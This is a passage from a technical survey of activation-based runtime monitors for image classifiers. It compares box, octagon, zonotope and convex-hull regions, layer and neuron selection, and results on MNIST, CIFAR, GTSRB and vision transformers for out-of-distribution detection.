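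The limit shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. The gap between the two datasets fits Henzinger and colleagues' finding that the traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, provided too little data for the monitor to converge sufficiently. They therefore raised τ from 0.07 to 0.3 for GTSRB and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

### Training on some of the classes

In the main experiment of the 2020 paper, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only k known classes of a dataset's n, varying k from 2 to n − 1. They reused the two network designs of Cheng and colleagues, one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the other for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For GTSRB, they report only the runs with k up to 20. Choosing a different set of k classes did not noticeably change the monitor's performance.

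They compared the box monitor with three alternatives. Two rejected an input when its softmax score fell below a threshold α, set to 0.9 in one and 0.99 in the other. The third, used only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, was the on-off monitor at the last hidden layer.

The softmax threshold is a special case of the box monitor. It uses only the output layer, and its box for a class requires that class's score to be between α and 1 but does not restrict the other scores. With n known classes, the largest softmax score is always at least 1/n, so Henzinger and colleagues also rescaled α to the range from 1/n to 1. With two known classes, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.95.

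They report that the box monitor was robust in all scenarios, while the softmax threshold did poorly when few classes were known, even after rescaling. Adding the test images of known classes to the record often barely changed the number of detections, which suggests that the boxes could grow without covering many novel inputs. The paper presents the detection rates only as bar charts, so it is hard to say how large the box monitor's advantage was.

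The evaluation also defines novelty detection broadly, counting a warning as correct whenever the network's label is wrong. Wu and colleagues object that this mixes novel inputs with misclassified inputs of known classes. The distinction matters little on MNIST, where the networks were about 99% accurate, but a lot on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%. The lowest figure probably belongs to the network with nine known classes. If so, that network mislabelled about 2,600 of the 9,000 test images from known classes, while only 1,000 test images were novel, so most of the inputs that the monitor was supposed to reject were misclassified images of known classes.

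### Why the softmax threshold fails there

The softmax scores of an input add up to one, so with three known classes they correspond to a point on a triangle. Each corner stands for complete certainty about one class, and the centre for complete indecision. Henzinger and colleagues plotted these points for a network that had learned three classes of Fashion-MNIST, using 1,000 images of each class and 1,000 of an unknown class. Images of the known classes gathered at the corners or along the edges, and so did most images of the unknown class, so a threshold has to be very high to separate the two groups.

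This is largely because the network is trained to move each training image towards its own corner, but sees no images that should end up near the centre. Training therefore doesn't teach it to lower its confidence for a novel input.

With two known classes, for example, the softmax score depends only on the difference between the two outputs. With a threshold of 0.95, the softmax monitor rejects a novel input only if the two outputs are within ln 19, or about 2.9, of each other. A box at an inner layer checks each neuron separately, so it can reject an input with an unusual activation vector even if the softmax score is high.

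Henzinger and colleagues tried combining the two checks, for example by rejecting inputs with the box monitor first and passing the rest to the softmax threshold, but found no combination that was clearly better.

### Later tests of the same monitor

Later results for boxes were less favourable. In *Into the Unknown* (2021), the same three researchers, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, compared the monitors in a setting where a person labels the inputs that draw warnings and the network then learns the new classes. Each network was first trained on about half the classes, and the monitors watched one layer. The table gives the share of warnings that were correct, meaning the network had mislabelled the input. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes.

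| Dataset | Box monitor | Softmax threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61% | 53% |
| GTSRB | 70% | 75% |
| EMNIST | 71% | 69% |

The softmax threshold was ahead on three of the five datasets. A monitor that warned at random was correct 48% of the time on MNIST and 50% on Fashion-MNIST, not far below the boxes. The comparison somewhat favors the random monitor, because the network learned fewer new classes with it, which left more unknown inputs to find. The figures also ignore misses, so a monitor could score well by warning only in obvious cases. They still show that the box monitor's advantage over softmax does not carry over to every setting. The number of layers may be one reason, since the monitor in the 2020 MNIST experiment watched four.

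Wu and colleagues also found many misses. They built monitors for a network trained on all ten MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST images as unknown inputs. At the output layer, the boxes were too coarse in most cases and accepted many pictures of clothing as digits. Lowering τ caught more of these pictures but made little difference for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9.

### Running times

Henzinger and colleagues measured the following times on a laptop with a four-core processor, averaged over their withheld-class runs.

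| Dataset | Clustering | Building the boxes | Checking the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s |

Clustering raises the training time on MNIST from the reported 8 seconds to about 166 seconds, roughly three and a half times the on-off monitor's 48 seconds.

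Clustering is slow because the search runs k-means again for each additional cluster. Wu and colleagues found that this search took most of the time in their experiments. They recommend trying τ values in descending order, so that each search can start from the number of clusters found for the previous value. Clustering GTSRB took far less time, probably because its higher τ ended the search sooner and its classes are small.

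Clustering happens before the network goes into operation. After that, checking an image took about 0.2 milliseconds on MNIST and 0.7 on GTSRB.

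## Empty space inside boxes and tighter shapes

A box does not record which values occurred together, so it can accept vectors far from all the training data. Suppose a class has four recorded vectors, (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). The two neurons' values never differ by more than 1 in these vectors. The box runs from 1 to 4 for both neurons, so it accepts (1, 4), where the values differ by 3. Cheng and colleagues draw a similar case in their 2023 tutorial, in which a novel input lies within the usual range of each of two neurons but outside the narrow ellipse that holds the training data.

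### How much of a box is empty

The empty share of a box is modest with two neurons but grows rapidly with each additional one. If the vectors of a class fill a ball and the box fits tightly around it, the ball's share of the box for d neurons is π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)). The function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n.

| Neurons | Share of the box inside the ball | Corners of the box |
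|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 84 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

The neurons need not have equal ranges. Stretching the box turns the ball into an ellipsoid and multiplies both volumes by the same factor.

Most of the remaining volume lies towards the corners. In a d-dimensional box with equal sides, a corner is √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, or 6.3 times as far for 40 neurons. The 6,000 or so training images of an MNIST digit can occupy at most 6,000 of the 40-neuron box's 1.1 trillion corners, or about one in 180 million.

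These figures measure volume, not the chance of a miss. Real activation vectors do not fill a ball, and those of novel inputs are not spread evenly over the box. If novel inputs rarely land near the corners, the empty space causes few misses.

Wu and colleagues measure the empty space by dividing the box around a class into cells and calculating the share of cells that the smaller boxes around its clusters touch. In their example with five vectors, the two smaller boxes touch seven of 25 cells, or 28%. The boxes actually cover less than half that share of the area, because the method counts a cell as fully covered if a box touches any part of it.

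### Formulas and storage

Several other shapes also contain every recorded vector, so they keep the same one-way guarantee. The table shows when each shape accepts a vector v, the numbers it must store for a layer of d neurons, and its area around the four vectors above.

| Shape | Accepts v if | Numbers stored | For 40 neurons | Area in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | the distance from v to a centre c is at most r | d + 1 | 41 | 14.1 |
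| Box | l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i for every neuron i | 2d | 80 | 9 |
| Box with neighbour differences | v is in the box and every v_(i+1) − v_i is within its recorded range | 4d − 2 | 158 | 5 |
| Octagon | v is in the box and v_i − v_j and v_i + v_j are within their recorded ranges for every pair | 2d² | 3,200 | 5 |
| Zonotope with k generators | v = c + t_1·g_1 + … + t_k·g_k with every t_j between −1 and 1 | d(k + 1) | 1,640 for k = 40 | 3 |
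| Convex hull of m vectors | v is a weighted average of the recorded vectors | up to m·d | 240,000 for m = 6,000 | 3 |

Checking a ball takes one distance calculation, about as much work as checking a box. But Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have different ranges. If one neuron varies between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 0.1, the ball needs a radius of at least 5, which lets the second neuron reach about 50 times its highest recorded value. In the example, the ball is larger than the box and accepts (0.8, 2.5), although the first neuron never fell below 1.

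The Mahalanobis distance corrects for unequal ranges and for neurons that vary together. The vectors within a fixed distance of the centre form a tilted ellipsoid, which can fit a narrow band of data. Cheng and colleagues use their two-neuron case to motivate this distance.

### Bounds on pairs of neurons

An octagon adds diagonal bounds to a box. It is called an octagon because with two neurons the shape has up to eight sides. In the example, v2 − v1 runs from −1 to 1 in the recorded vectors, so the octagon rejects (1, 4), where the difference is 3. It still accepts (1.5, 2.5), which lies outside the convex hull.

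The number of bounds and the time needed for a check both grow with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 40 neurons needs 3,200 bounds and one of 160 neurons needs 51,200, compared with 80 and 320 for a box.

More bounds also mean more chances of a false alarm. The earlier limit of 2d/(m + 1) on a box's false alarm rate holds because each bound comes from one extreme vector. The same argument gives 2d²/(m + 1) for an octagon. For an MNIST digit with 6,000 images and a layer of 40 neurons, the limit rises from 1.3% to 53%. For an average traffic sign with 912 images and 84 neurons, it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Actual rates may be much lower, but an octagon needs far more data before anyone can trust it not to warn about ordinary inputs.

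In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues compared ball, octagon and box monitors on MNIST, all watching the next-to-last layer. An octagon always lies inside the box around the same vectors, so it must catch at least as many novel inputs as the box and raise at least as many false alarms. They then added a box monitor that watched four layers. It detected more novel inputs than the octagons, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons. Both times are probably for checking the 10,000 test images, since they also report 2 seconds for that task.

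The result is a good reason to use boxes on several layers, but it doesn't show that boxes are a better shape than octagons. The box monitor used three more layers than the octagon monitor, and any of its four layers could trigger a warning. A like-for-like comparison would have used octagons on the same four layers, which would have taken much more time.

Bounding the differences only between neighbouring neurons is a compromise that takes less computation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used it for a network developed at Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove properties of the network for every vector in the accepted region, but recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum often made the region far too large. So in some cases they also recorded the smallest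 and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer.

Bounding the differences between neighbouring neurons adds 78 numbers for a layer of 40 neurons, and graphics processors can compute the differences in parallel. These bounds cover only 39 of the layer's 780 pairs. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so neighbours are no more likely to vary together than any other two neurons. Choosing the 39 most strongly correlated pairs would add the same number of values and should exclude more empty space. The 2019 paper doesn't measure how much the differences shrank the region.

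### Zonotopes

In the standard definition, given in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), a zonotope is the set of all points you can reach by starting from a centre c and adding a multiple between −1 and 1 of each of its generators, which are fixed vectors g_1 to g_k. A box is the special case with one generator along each neuron's axis. Generators can also point in other directions, which lets the shape follow neurons that vary together.

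The zonotope with centre (2.5, 2.5) and generators (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) has the example's four vectors as its corners. Reaching (1, 4) would require multiplying the generators by −3 and 3, outside the allowed range of −1 to 1, so the monitor warns.

With more generators than neurons, many combinations of multiples can produce the same vector. To find out whether any of them stays within the limits, the monitor has to solve a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. If there are exactly as many generators as neurons and none is a combination of the others, only one combination is possible, and the monitor can find it by multiplying by a matrix computed in advance. This takes 1,600 multiplications for 40 neurons. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses this special case to check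 whether one shape contains another, and combines it with a box to get a tighter shape than either alone.

Building a zonotope is harder than checking whether a vector lies inside it. A set of vectors has exactly one tightest box but usually no single tightest zonotope, so the engineer has to choose the generators. A zonotope is also symmetric about its centre, so if it extends far in one direction to cover the data, it must extend equally far in the opposite direction. This could leave empty space inside the shape for ReLU layers, where many values are zero and a few are large.

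Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes and polyhedra for their monitor but chose boxes. They based this choice on a preliminary study, for which they published no figures, and on the memory and computation needed to store, build, check and resize the other shapes.

No monitor published between 2023 and 2026 appears to use a zonotope as the accepted region for recorded activations. Zonotopes are common in network verification, where they bound the activations that small changes to an input can cause, and they also appear in monitors of physical systems. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) tests several ways of simplifying zonotopes in a monitor for a mobile robot, and measures the resulting loss of precision and false alarms. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* also aims to keep the number of generators manageable as new sensor readings arrive. Both papers use zonotopes to track the state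 of a system, not the activations of a network.

### Convex hulls

The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the recorded vectors, so any other convex shape around them has at least as much empty space. It consists of every vector α_1·s_1 + … + α_m·s_m, where s_1 to s_m are the recorded vectors and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1.

Describing the hull by its faces is impractical in high dimensions because there can be an enormous number of them. The monitor can instead keep the recorded vectors and solve a linear program for each new input, with one unknown weight per recorded vector and d + 1 equations. If no suitable weights exist, some hyperplane separates the new vector from all the recorded ones. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) describes the test in terms of this hyperplane.

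The convex hull is so tight that almost every new input falls outside it, which is a bigger problem than the computation it requires. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons and found that every test image fell outside the hull of the entire training set at that layer. The hull of a single class lies inside that larger hull, so a monitor that accepted only vectors inside the class hull would have warned on every test image, although the network classified more than 90% of them correctly.

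Theoretical work supports this. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more dimensions than data points, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that for any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull.

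*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) studies a detector that accepts only points inside the convex hull of its training sample, assuming that the known data occupy a convex region. The detector works in one dimension, but in two or more it fails on some distributions because the hull of any finite sample covers almost none of the data. For example, if the data lie on the rim of a disc, the hull of a sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at the sampled points, so every new point on the rim lies outside it.

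The hull is more useful if the monitor tolerates a small distance from it. Yousefzadeh's first test image, a cat, was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the decision boundary, the nearest point at which the network would change its answer. The hull was closer than the decision boundary for 78.3% of the test images. Moving all the test images to the nearest point of the hull did not change the network's accuracy, so the gap between the hull and ordinary new inputs seems to have little effect on classification.

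*p-DkNN* (2022) describes a detector that uses this idea as a second check, rejecting an input if its distance from the hull of the predicted class exceeds a calibrated threshold. The check never rejects a recorded vector, whose distance is zero. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that distance from the MNIST hull, measured on raw pixels, separates most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 ones, though digits and colour photographs are easy to tell apart. Later work that uses hulls as accepted regions for activations seems as scarce as later work on zonotopes.

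### Searching the corners of a box

Engineers can also keep the box and look for its emptiest corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. They define a corner as a small region in which every neuron is within a margin δ of its lower or upper bound. A box over d neurons has 2^d corners, too many to list.

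The method encodes each neuron's position in its range as a string of two or more bits. With three bits, 000 means close to the lower bound and 111 close to the upper bound, while 001 and 011 stand for the lower and upper halves of the space between. Neighbouring positions differ in one bit, so the Hamming distance between two vectors' strings counts the steps between their positions, added up over all neurons. The search then has four steps:

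1. Encode every training vector and store the strings in a BDD.
2. Build a second BDD for all corners, which are the strings where each neuron's bits are either all 0 or all 1.
3. Remove the training strings from the set of corners. This leaves the unsupported corners, which contain no training vector.
4. Enlarge the set of training strings to include everything within Δ bits, in the same way as the 2018 on-off monitor enlarges its patterns, and remove these strings too.

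Every remaining corner differs from every training vector by at least Δ + 1 bits.

The BDD makes the second step efficient. With three bits per neuron, a diagram for 40 neurons needs only 200 nodes to represent all 1.1 trillion corners. The training strings are harder to store. Even with two bits per neuron, the 84-neuron GTSRB layer needs 168 variables, close to the practical limit of about 200 that the 2018 paper gave.

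The paper illustrates the filter with two neurons, each encoded in three bits. The corners 000111 and 111000 contain no training vector. One training vector has the string 011000, which is one bit from 111000, while the closest training string to 000111 is two bits away. So with Δ = 1, the search returns only 000111, where the first neuron is near its minimum and the second near its maximum.

If the monitor has several boxes, a corner of one may lie inside another. The method searches each box separately and then discards a corner if its outermost point lies inside another box by more than the margin δ. This check takes at most k·d steps per corner for k boxes. But the other box also contains empty space, so the check may discard corners that are far from all the data.

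Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 unsupported corners from each of two networks, one for MNIST and one for GTSRB. They drew ten random points from each corner and fed them directly into the layers after the monitored layer. The MNIST network gave many of these points a high softmax score, including points from corners more than three bits from any training vector. The box monitor raises no alarm for such points, and a softmax threshold would often accept them too.

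They then retrained only the layers after the watched one, using the original training vectors and the corner points. The target for each corner point was a score of 0.1 for each of the ten digits. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the recorded vectors and the box remained valid. After retraining, the corner points had an average softmax score of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training set and rose from 98.80% to 98.84% on the test set.

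The box still accepts these corners, so the retraining helps only if the system also checks the softmax score. The evaluation appears to use the same corners as the retraining, so it doesn't show that the network became less confident in the many other corners.

It is also unclear how many of these corners images can reach. The researchers first tried to assemble such images by hand, using heat maps of the image parts that drive each neuron to its highest and lowest values. This failed because the parts overlapped. On a 20 km/h sign, for example, largely the same area produced both extremes for a neuron.

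Cheng and colleagues next used gradient descent to change the pixels of existing images in small steps, aiming for a vector in a chosen corner and a wrong prediction. This worked in some cases. One altered image of a 1 produced a vector in a corner and was classified as a 4. When the margin δ was narrow, the search often had difficulty reaching a specific corner. Proving that no image can reach that corner would require formal verification, because a failed search may have missed one. For unrealistic corners, they suggest replacing the box with several smaller ones that leave those corners out.

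## Which layers and neurons to watch

Even a tight shape helps little at a layer where known and unknown objects produce similar activation vectors. The monitors in the founding papers watched layers near the output because neurons there represent high-level features, but the papers gave no rule for choosing among those layers. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and his co-authors acknowledge that the methods they present do not settle which layer to watch. Later experiments suggest that the best choice depends on the kind of unfamiliar input the monitor has to catch.

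### What a layer's depth can reveal

In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on a patch of the image, and the patch grows with depth. In the MNIST network that Cheng and colleagues monitored, a neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and one in the second depends on 14 by 14, a quarter of the image. Neurons in the fully connected layers depend on the whole image. Early layers can therefore respond only to local properties such as edges, colours and fine textures, while deep layers can respond to whole objects.

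Fog or a dirty lens changes local properties across an image but not the objects in it, an example of covariate shift. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found the early ones to be good candidates for detecting such shifts, though the best layer varied with the out-of-distribution dataset. To show how much a perfect choice would gain, the paper used an oracle that knows the best layer for each dataset, which a monitor in operation doesn't have.

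Early layers can also mislead a detector. One version of the Mahalanobis method combines distances from several depths. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) lists an AUROC of 99.17% for this version at separating MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 images, but only 52.47%, close to chance, at separating photographs of places. White digits on black have unusual edges and colours, whereas a photograph of a street has much the same local properties as a photograph of a truck. On images that resemble CIFAR-10 but come from outside it, Yahiaoui and colleagues report 60.43% for the multi-layer version and 84.20% for the ordinary one.

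The best depth can even vary with the kind of image within the same model. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports this for a medical model that matches images with text. Its method compares sets of layers by their scores on normal images, so it needs no out-of-distribution examples. Every set includes the final layer, a rule *Mysteries of the Deep* also follows because that layer does well on its own.

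### One monitor per layer or one for all

Engineers can build a separate monitor for each watched layer and accept an input only if every monitor accepts it. Alternatively, they can join the layers' activation vectors end to end and build one monitor on the combined vector.

With one box per class, separate monitors for each layer accept the same inputs as a joined monitor, because a box bounds each neuron separately. The two designs differ once a class has several boxes. Suppose sevens with a crossbar have one box and sevens without have another. Separate monitors accept an input that falls in the crossbar box at one layer and the other box at the next, but a joined monitor rejects it because no training image produced that combination.

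Henzinger and colleagues gave up this precision and chose separate monitors because clustering works poorly on long vectors. They also argued that dependencies between layers matter less in a network built as a hierarchy, but they did not test the joined version.

A monitor's size also depends on the abstraction. The last three hidden layers of the MNIST network have 160, 80 and 40 neurons. Boxes need 560 numbers per cluster whether the layers have separate monitors or one joined monitor. Octagons need 67,200 for separate monitors and 156,800 for a joined one. A joined on-off monitor would need a decision diagram with 280 variables, above the practical limit of about 200.

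Yahiaoui and colleagues can afford joined vectors because they cluster only on how active each channel is. For CIFAR-100 the clustering took 14 seconds.

The network computes each layer from the ones before it, so a later layer adds no new information about the input. Its bounds can still help, because a later neuron computes a weighted sum of earlier ones, and a bound on that sum works like a diagonal bound on the earlier layer. For example, a box around the recorded vectors (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4) also accepts (4, 1) and (1, 4). If a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(v1 − v2), its recorded values run from 0 to 1. A monitor on that layer warns about (4, 1), which gives 3, but misses (1, 4), because ReLU turns −3 into 0, which is within the recorded range.

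A monitor that reads values before the activation function would catch both vectors, since v1 − v2 ranges only from −1 to 1 in the record. Yahiaoui and colleagues read their hidden layers before activation.

### Combinations of layers on MNIST

In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the last three hidden layers of the MNIST network, with a separate box monitor for each layer and a varying number of known digits. Adding a layer can only add warnings, since a warning from any one monitor is enough. Most of the added warnings in their tests were correct.

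When the network was trained on many digits, the last hidden layer alone was precise enough. When it was trained on few, combinations of layers detected more novel inputs, and all three layers together did better than any single one. The results appear only as a bar chart, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

One plausible reason is that a network that only has to tell two digits apart needs few features in its last hidden layer, while earlier layers still carry others that could expose a third digit. The test set also plays a part, because only about 1,000 of its 10,000 images are novel when nine digits are known, compared with about 8,000 when two are known. With far fewer novel images to detect, differences between the monitors look smaller.

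### One value per channel

These were fully connected layers. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018 that one can also treat a convolutional layer as fully connected, with a weight of zero for every missing connection. The monitor then watches every position of every channel, which can mean hundreds of thousands of values.

Besides size, object position also causes problems. Suppose a channel has four positions in a row, and a training image produces the values (−1, 3, −2, −1) before the activation function. If the object moves slightly to the right, the values might become (−1, −1, 3, −2). The network may well classify both images alike, but a monitor that bounds each position separately would warn. With many training images, the object will have appeared almost everywhere, so each position's range becomes wide enough to accept a strong response. The box formed by these ranges then also accepts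 strong responses at all positions at once.

Yahiaoui and colleagues replace each channel c with three numbers, computed over its H × W positions from the values A before the activation function:

- the share of positions where the channel is active, f = (number of positions with A > 0) / (H·W)
- the minimum, m = min A
- the maximum, M = max A

Both versions of the example give f = 0.25, m = −2 and M = 3, so the shift no longer matters. But the summaries discard the arrangement, so an image with familiar parts in the wrong places can pass the monitor unless a deeper layer responds to the arrangement.

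Most image networks average the values within each of their last channels, which hides how the response is spread. A channel with one value of 8 and fifteen zeros has the same average, 0.5, as a channel with sixteen values of 0.5, but the two differ in their maximum and in their share of active values. This difference matters because *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that normal inputs are much more likely than foreign ones to produce a few strong responses within a channel.

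Yahiaoui and colleagues also divide each layer's list of minima by the square root of the sum of its squares, and do the same for the maxima and the next-to-last layer. This keeps the relative strength of the channels but removes the overall strength. The monitor therefore tolerates a uniformly stronger or weaker response, but it becomes less sensitive to foreign inputs that differ mainly in having a weak response everywhere.

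### Adding earlier layers on CIFAR

In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues measured what each additional convolutional layer contributes, using ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their detector scores an input by the number of bounds it violates in the best-fitting box of its predicted class. The far out-of-distribution inputs were digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. The near ones came from TinyImageNet and whichever CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on. The table shows the AUROC.

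| Watched layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-to-last layer only | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| With the last convolutional layer | 92.94% | 90.25% | 84.74% | 77.73% |
| With the last two | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |
| With the last three | 95.24% | 90.75% | 90.01% | 77.05% |
| With the last four | 95.45% | 90.68% | 89.91% | 76.21% |

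Adding three layers improved far detection on CIFAR-100 by 6.5 percentage points but lowered near detection by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, near detection hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the fall to the local properties that early layers capture. Foreign images that resemble the training data share these properties, so the added bounds do little to detect them, and ordinary images violate some of the bounds by chance.

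This explanation doesn't fit the first step well. Almost three quarters of the loss on near inputs came from adding the last convolutional layer, which is directly before the next-to-last layer and so isn't early. The scoring method may matter more, because it counts every violation equally. The next-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 supplies 512 values, while each of its last convolutional layers supplies 1,536 summaries, so with three such layers the summaries make up 90% of the bounds. The researchers suggest weighting the bounds by each channel's importance as a next step.

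The summaries also vary in quality. Using only the active share gave the best result on far inputs for CIFAR-10, 95.83%, but the worst on near inputs for CIFAR-100, 72.06%. On those near inputs, minima alone reached 77.92%, slightly more than the 77.45% for all the features together.

Detection may have worsened more on CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The detector splits a class of n images into about √n groups, which leaves about 23 images per box for CIFAR-100 and 71 for CIFAR-10. Bounds based on 23 images are noisy, and each added layer adds 1,536 more bounds.

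A different detector also improved on far inputs when it used more layers. Liu and colleagues score each neuron by how often its values on the training data were close to its current value. On CIFAR-100, their AUROC was 58.37% with only the last of the ResNet's four stages, 85.25% with the last two and 86.98% with all four. On ImageNet, it rose only from 94.57% to 95.29%. The comparison included no near inputs, so it could not have shown a loss on them.

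For their main tests, Yahiaoui and colleagues chose to monitor the next-to-last layer along with the last two convolutional layers for CIFAR and only the last convolutional layer for ImageNet. A system that mainly has to recognise a new kind of vehicle among known vehicles might do better monitoring only the next-to-last layer.

### Choosing neurons

To choose neurons in a wide layer, Cheng and colleagues compute the derivative ∂n_c/∂n_i, which measures how much the output for class c changes when neuron i changes slightly. They keep the neurons whose derivatives have large absolute values. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the derivative is the weight that connects it to the output for class c, provided the output layer has no activation function.

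The monitor then ignores the neurons left out, 63 of 84 in the stop-sign monitor. A neuron that doesn't affect the score can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier network with two watched neurons, the score for class B is 1.6·v1, so the rule would keep only v1 for that class. The monitor would accept the vector (0.40, 0.10), although v2 never fell below 0.45 in the training data for class B.

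The 2023 tutorial describes a regularity rule that selects neurons whose values before the activation function are always positive, or always negative, for the training images of a class. The monitor warns if more than a set number of these neurons leave their bounds. The selected neurons may have little influence on the output, but a change of sign in one of them is unusual by construction.

Evidence from other detectors does not favour selecting by influence alone. DICE keeps only the weights that contribute most to the output, then computes a score. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compared DICE with the same kind of score on the complete network, and DICE had the lower AUROC in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. Influence seems more useful as a multiplier. Liu and colleagues multiply each neuron's value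 by a gradient of the network's output. In an ImageNet test with 95% of normal inputs accepted, this cut the share of foreign inputs accepted from 35.72% to 16.58%.

### Principal components

Henzinger and colleagues mention principal component analysis as a way to find the relevant neurons for a class, but leave it to future work. The analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Using these directions as axes rotates the coordinate system, so a box along the new axes can follow the way neurons vary together.

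For the four vectors (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), the main direction is the diagonal along which both neurons rise, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. The rotated box has an area of 6, compared with 9 for the ordinary box, and rejects (1, 4). For a layer of 40 neurons, the rotation takes 1,600 multiplications per input.

Analysts often shorten the vector by keeping only the main directions. In the example, the monitor would then check only that v1 + v2 lies between 2 and 8. The vector (1, 4) has a sum of 5, so the monitor would accept it again. It could detect this vector only by checking the discarded direction, in which the training data barely vary.

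ViM, a detector in Guglielmo and Masana's overview, uses these minor directions. It measures how much of an activation vector lies outside the main directions of the training data and lowers the input's score accordingly. ViM had the highest AUROC on far inputs for both transformers that Yahiaoui and colleagues tested, but it did worse than the softmax score on near inputs for CIFAR-100. It is therefore safer for a monitor to rotate activations onto all the principal components than to keep only some of them.

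### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a stack of encoder blocks, each with a self-attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Many transformers add a class token, whose final values go to the classifier. A monitor that reads only this token does not have to handle the different patch positions.

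Most of these networks don't use ReLU at the watched layer. Of ten leading ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have a next-to-last layer without negative values. When a layer can output negative values, zero no longer marks a neuron as inactive, so an on-off monitor needs other thresholds, such as the per-neuron averages that Cheng suggested. The proof by Olber and colleagues that a training image does not change the weights of inactive neurons also depends on ReLU.

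Some detectors work poorly when activations can be negative. SCALE divides the sum of all activations by the sum of the largest ones. This ratio is at least 1 if no activation is negative, but can otherwise fall below zero. SCALE's AUROC was 90.42% on a ResNet-50 and 68.64% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

Boxes don't require this assumption. Yahiaoui and colleagues applied theirs to the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, watching only the output of the last encoder block. They counted violations for every class and weighted each count by the class's softmax score. On ImageNet, the AUROC for far inputs was 92.02% with ViT-B/16 and 92.98% with Swin-T, and for near inputs it was 82.33% and 83.02%. The same method with a ResNet-50 reached 95.11% on far inputs and 78.60% on near ones, so the transformers did better on the near inputs, which are harder. Liu and colleagues also obtained an AUROC above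 91% with ViT-B/16 on each of three far datasets, though they built the record from 50,000 training images instead of the 1,000 they used for each ResNet.

Neither group compared blocks within a transformer. The closest evidence comes from *Layer by layer, module by module*, in which Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the intermediate activations of pretrained vision transformers. Deeper layers lost accuracy mainly when the new images differed from the pretraining data. Activations inside the feedforward network worked best when the difference was large, and the normalised output of the self-attention module worked best when it was small. The output of a whole block, which is the usual choice, was not the best in either case. These experiments measured how well the activations separate known classes, but a monitor also needs activations that change when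 the class is unknown.

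## How coarse the accepted region should be

Once engineers have chosen the neurons to watch, they have to decide how far the accepted region should reach beyond the recorded activation vectors. The monitor warns about ordinary inputs if the region is too fine and accepts unfamiliar ones if it is too coarse. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues described the aim as a region that is "abstract enough, but not too abstract". Engineers can control the coarseness in four main ways.

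| Control | Change that makes the region coarser | What the monitor then also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance γ for on-off patterns | raise γ | patterns with more differing bits |
| Box enlargement | raise the factor | values somewhat beyond the recorded range |
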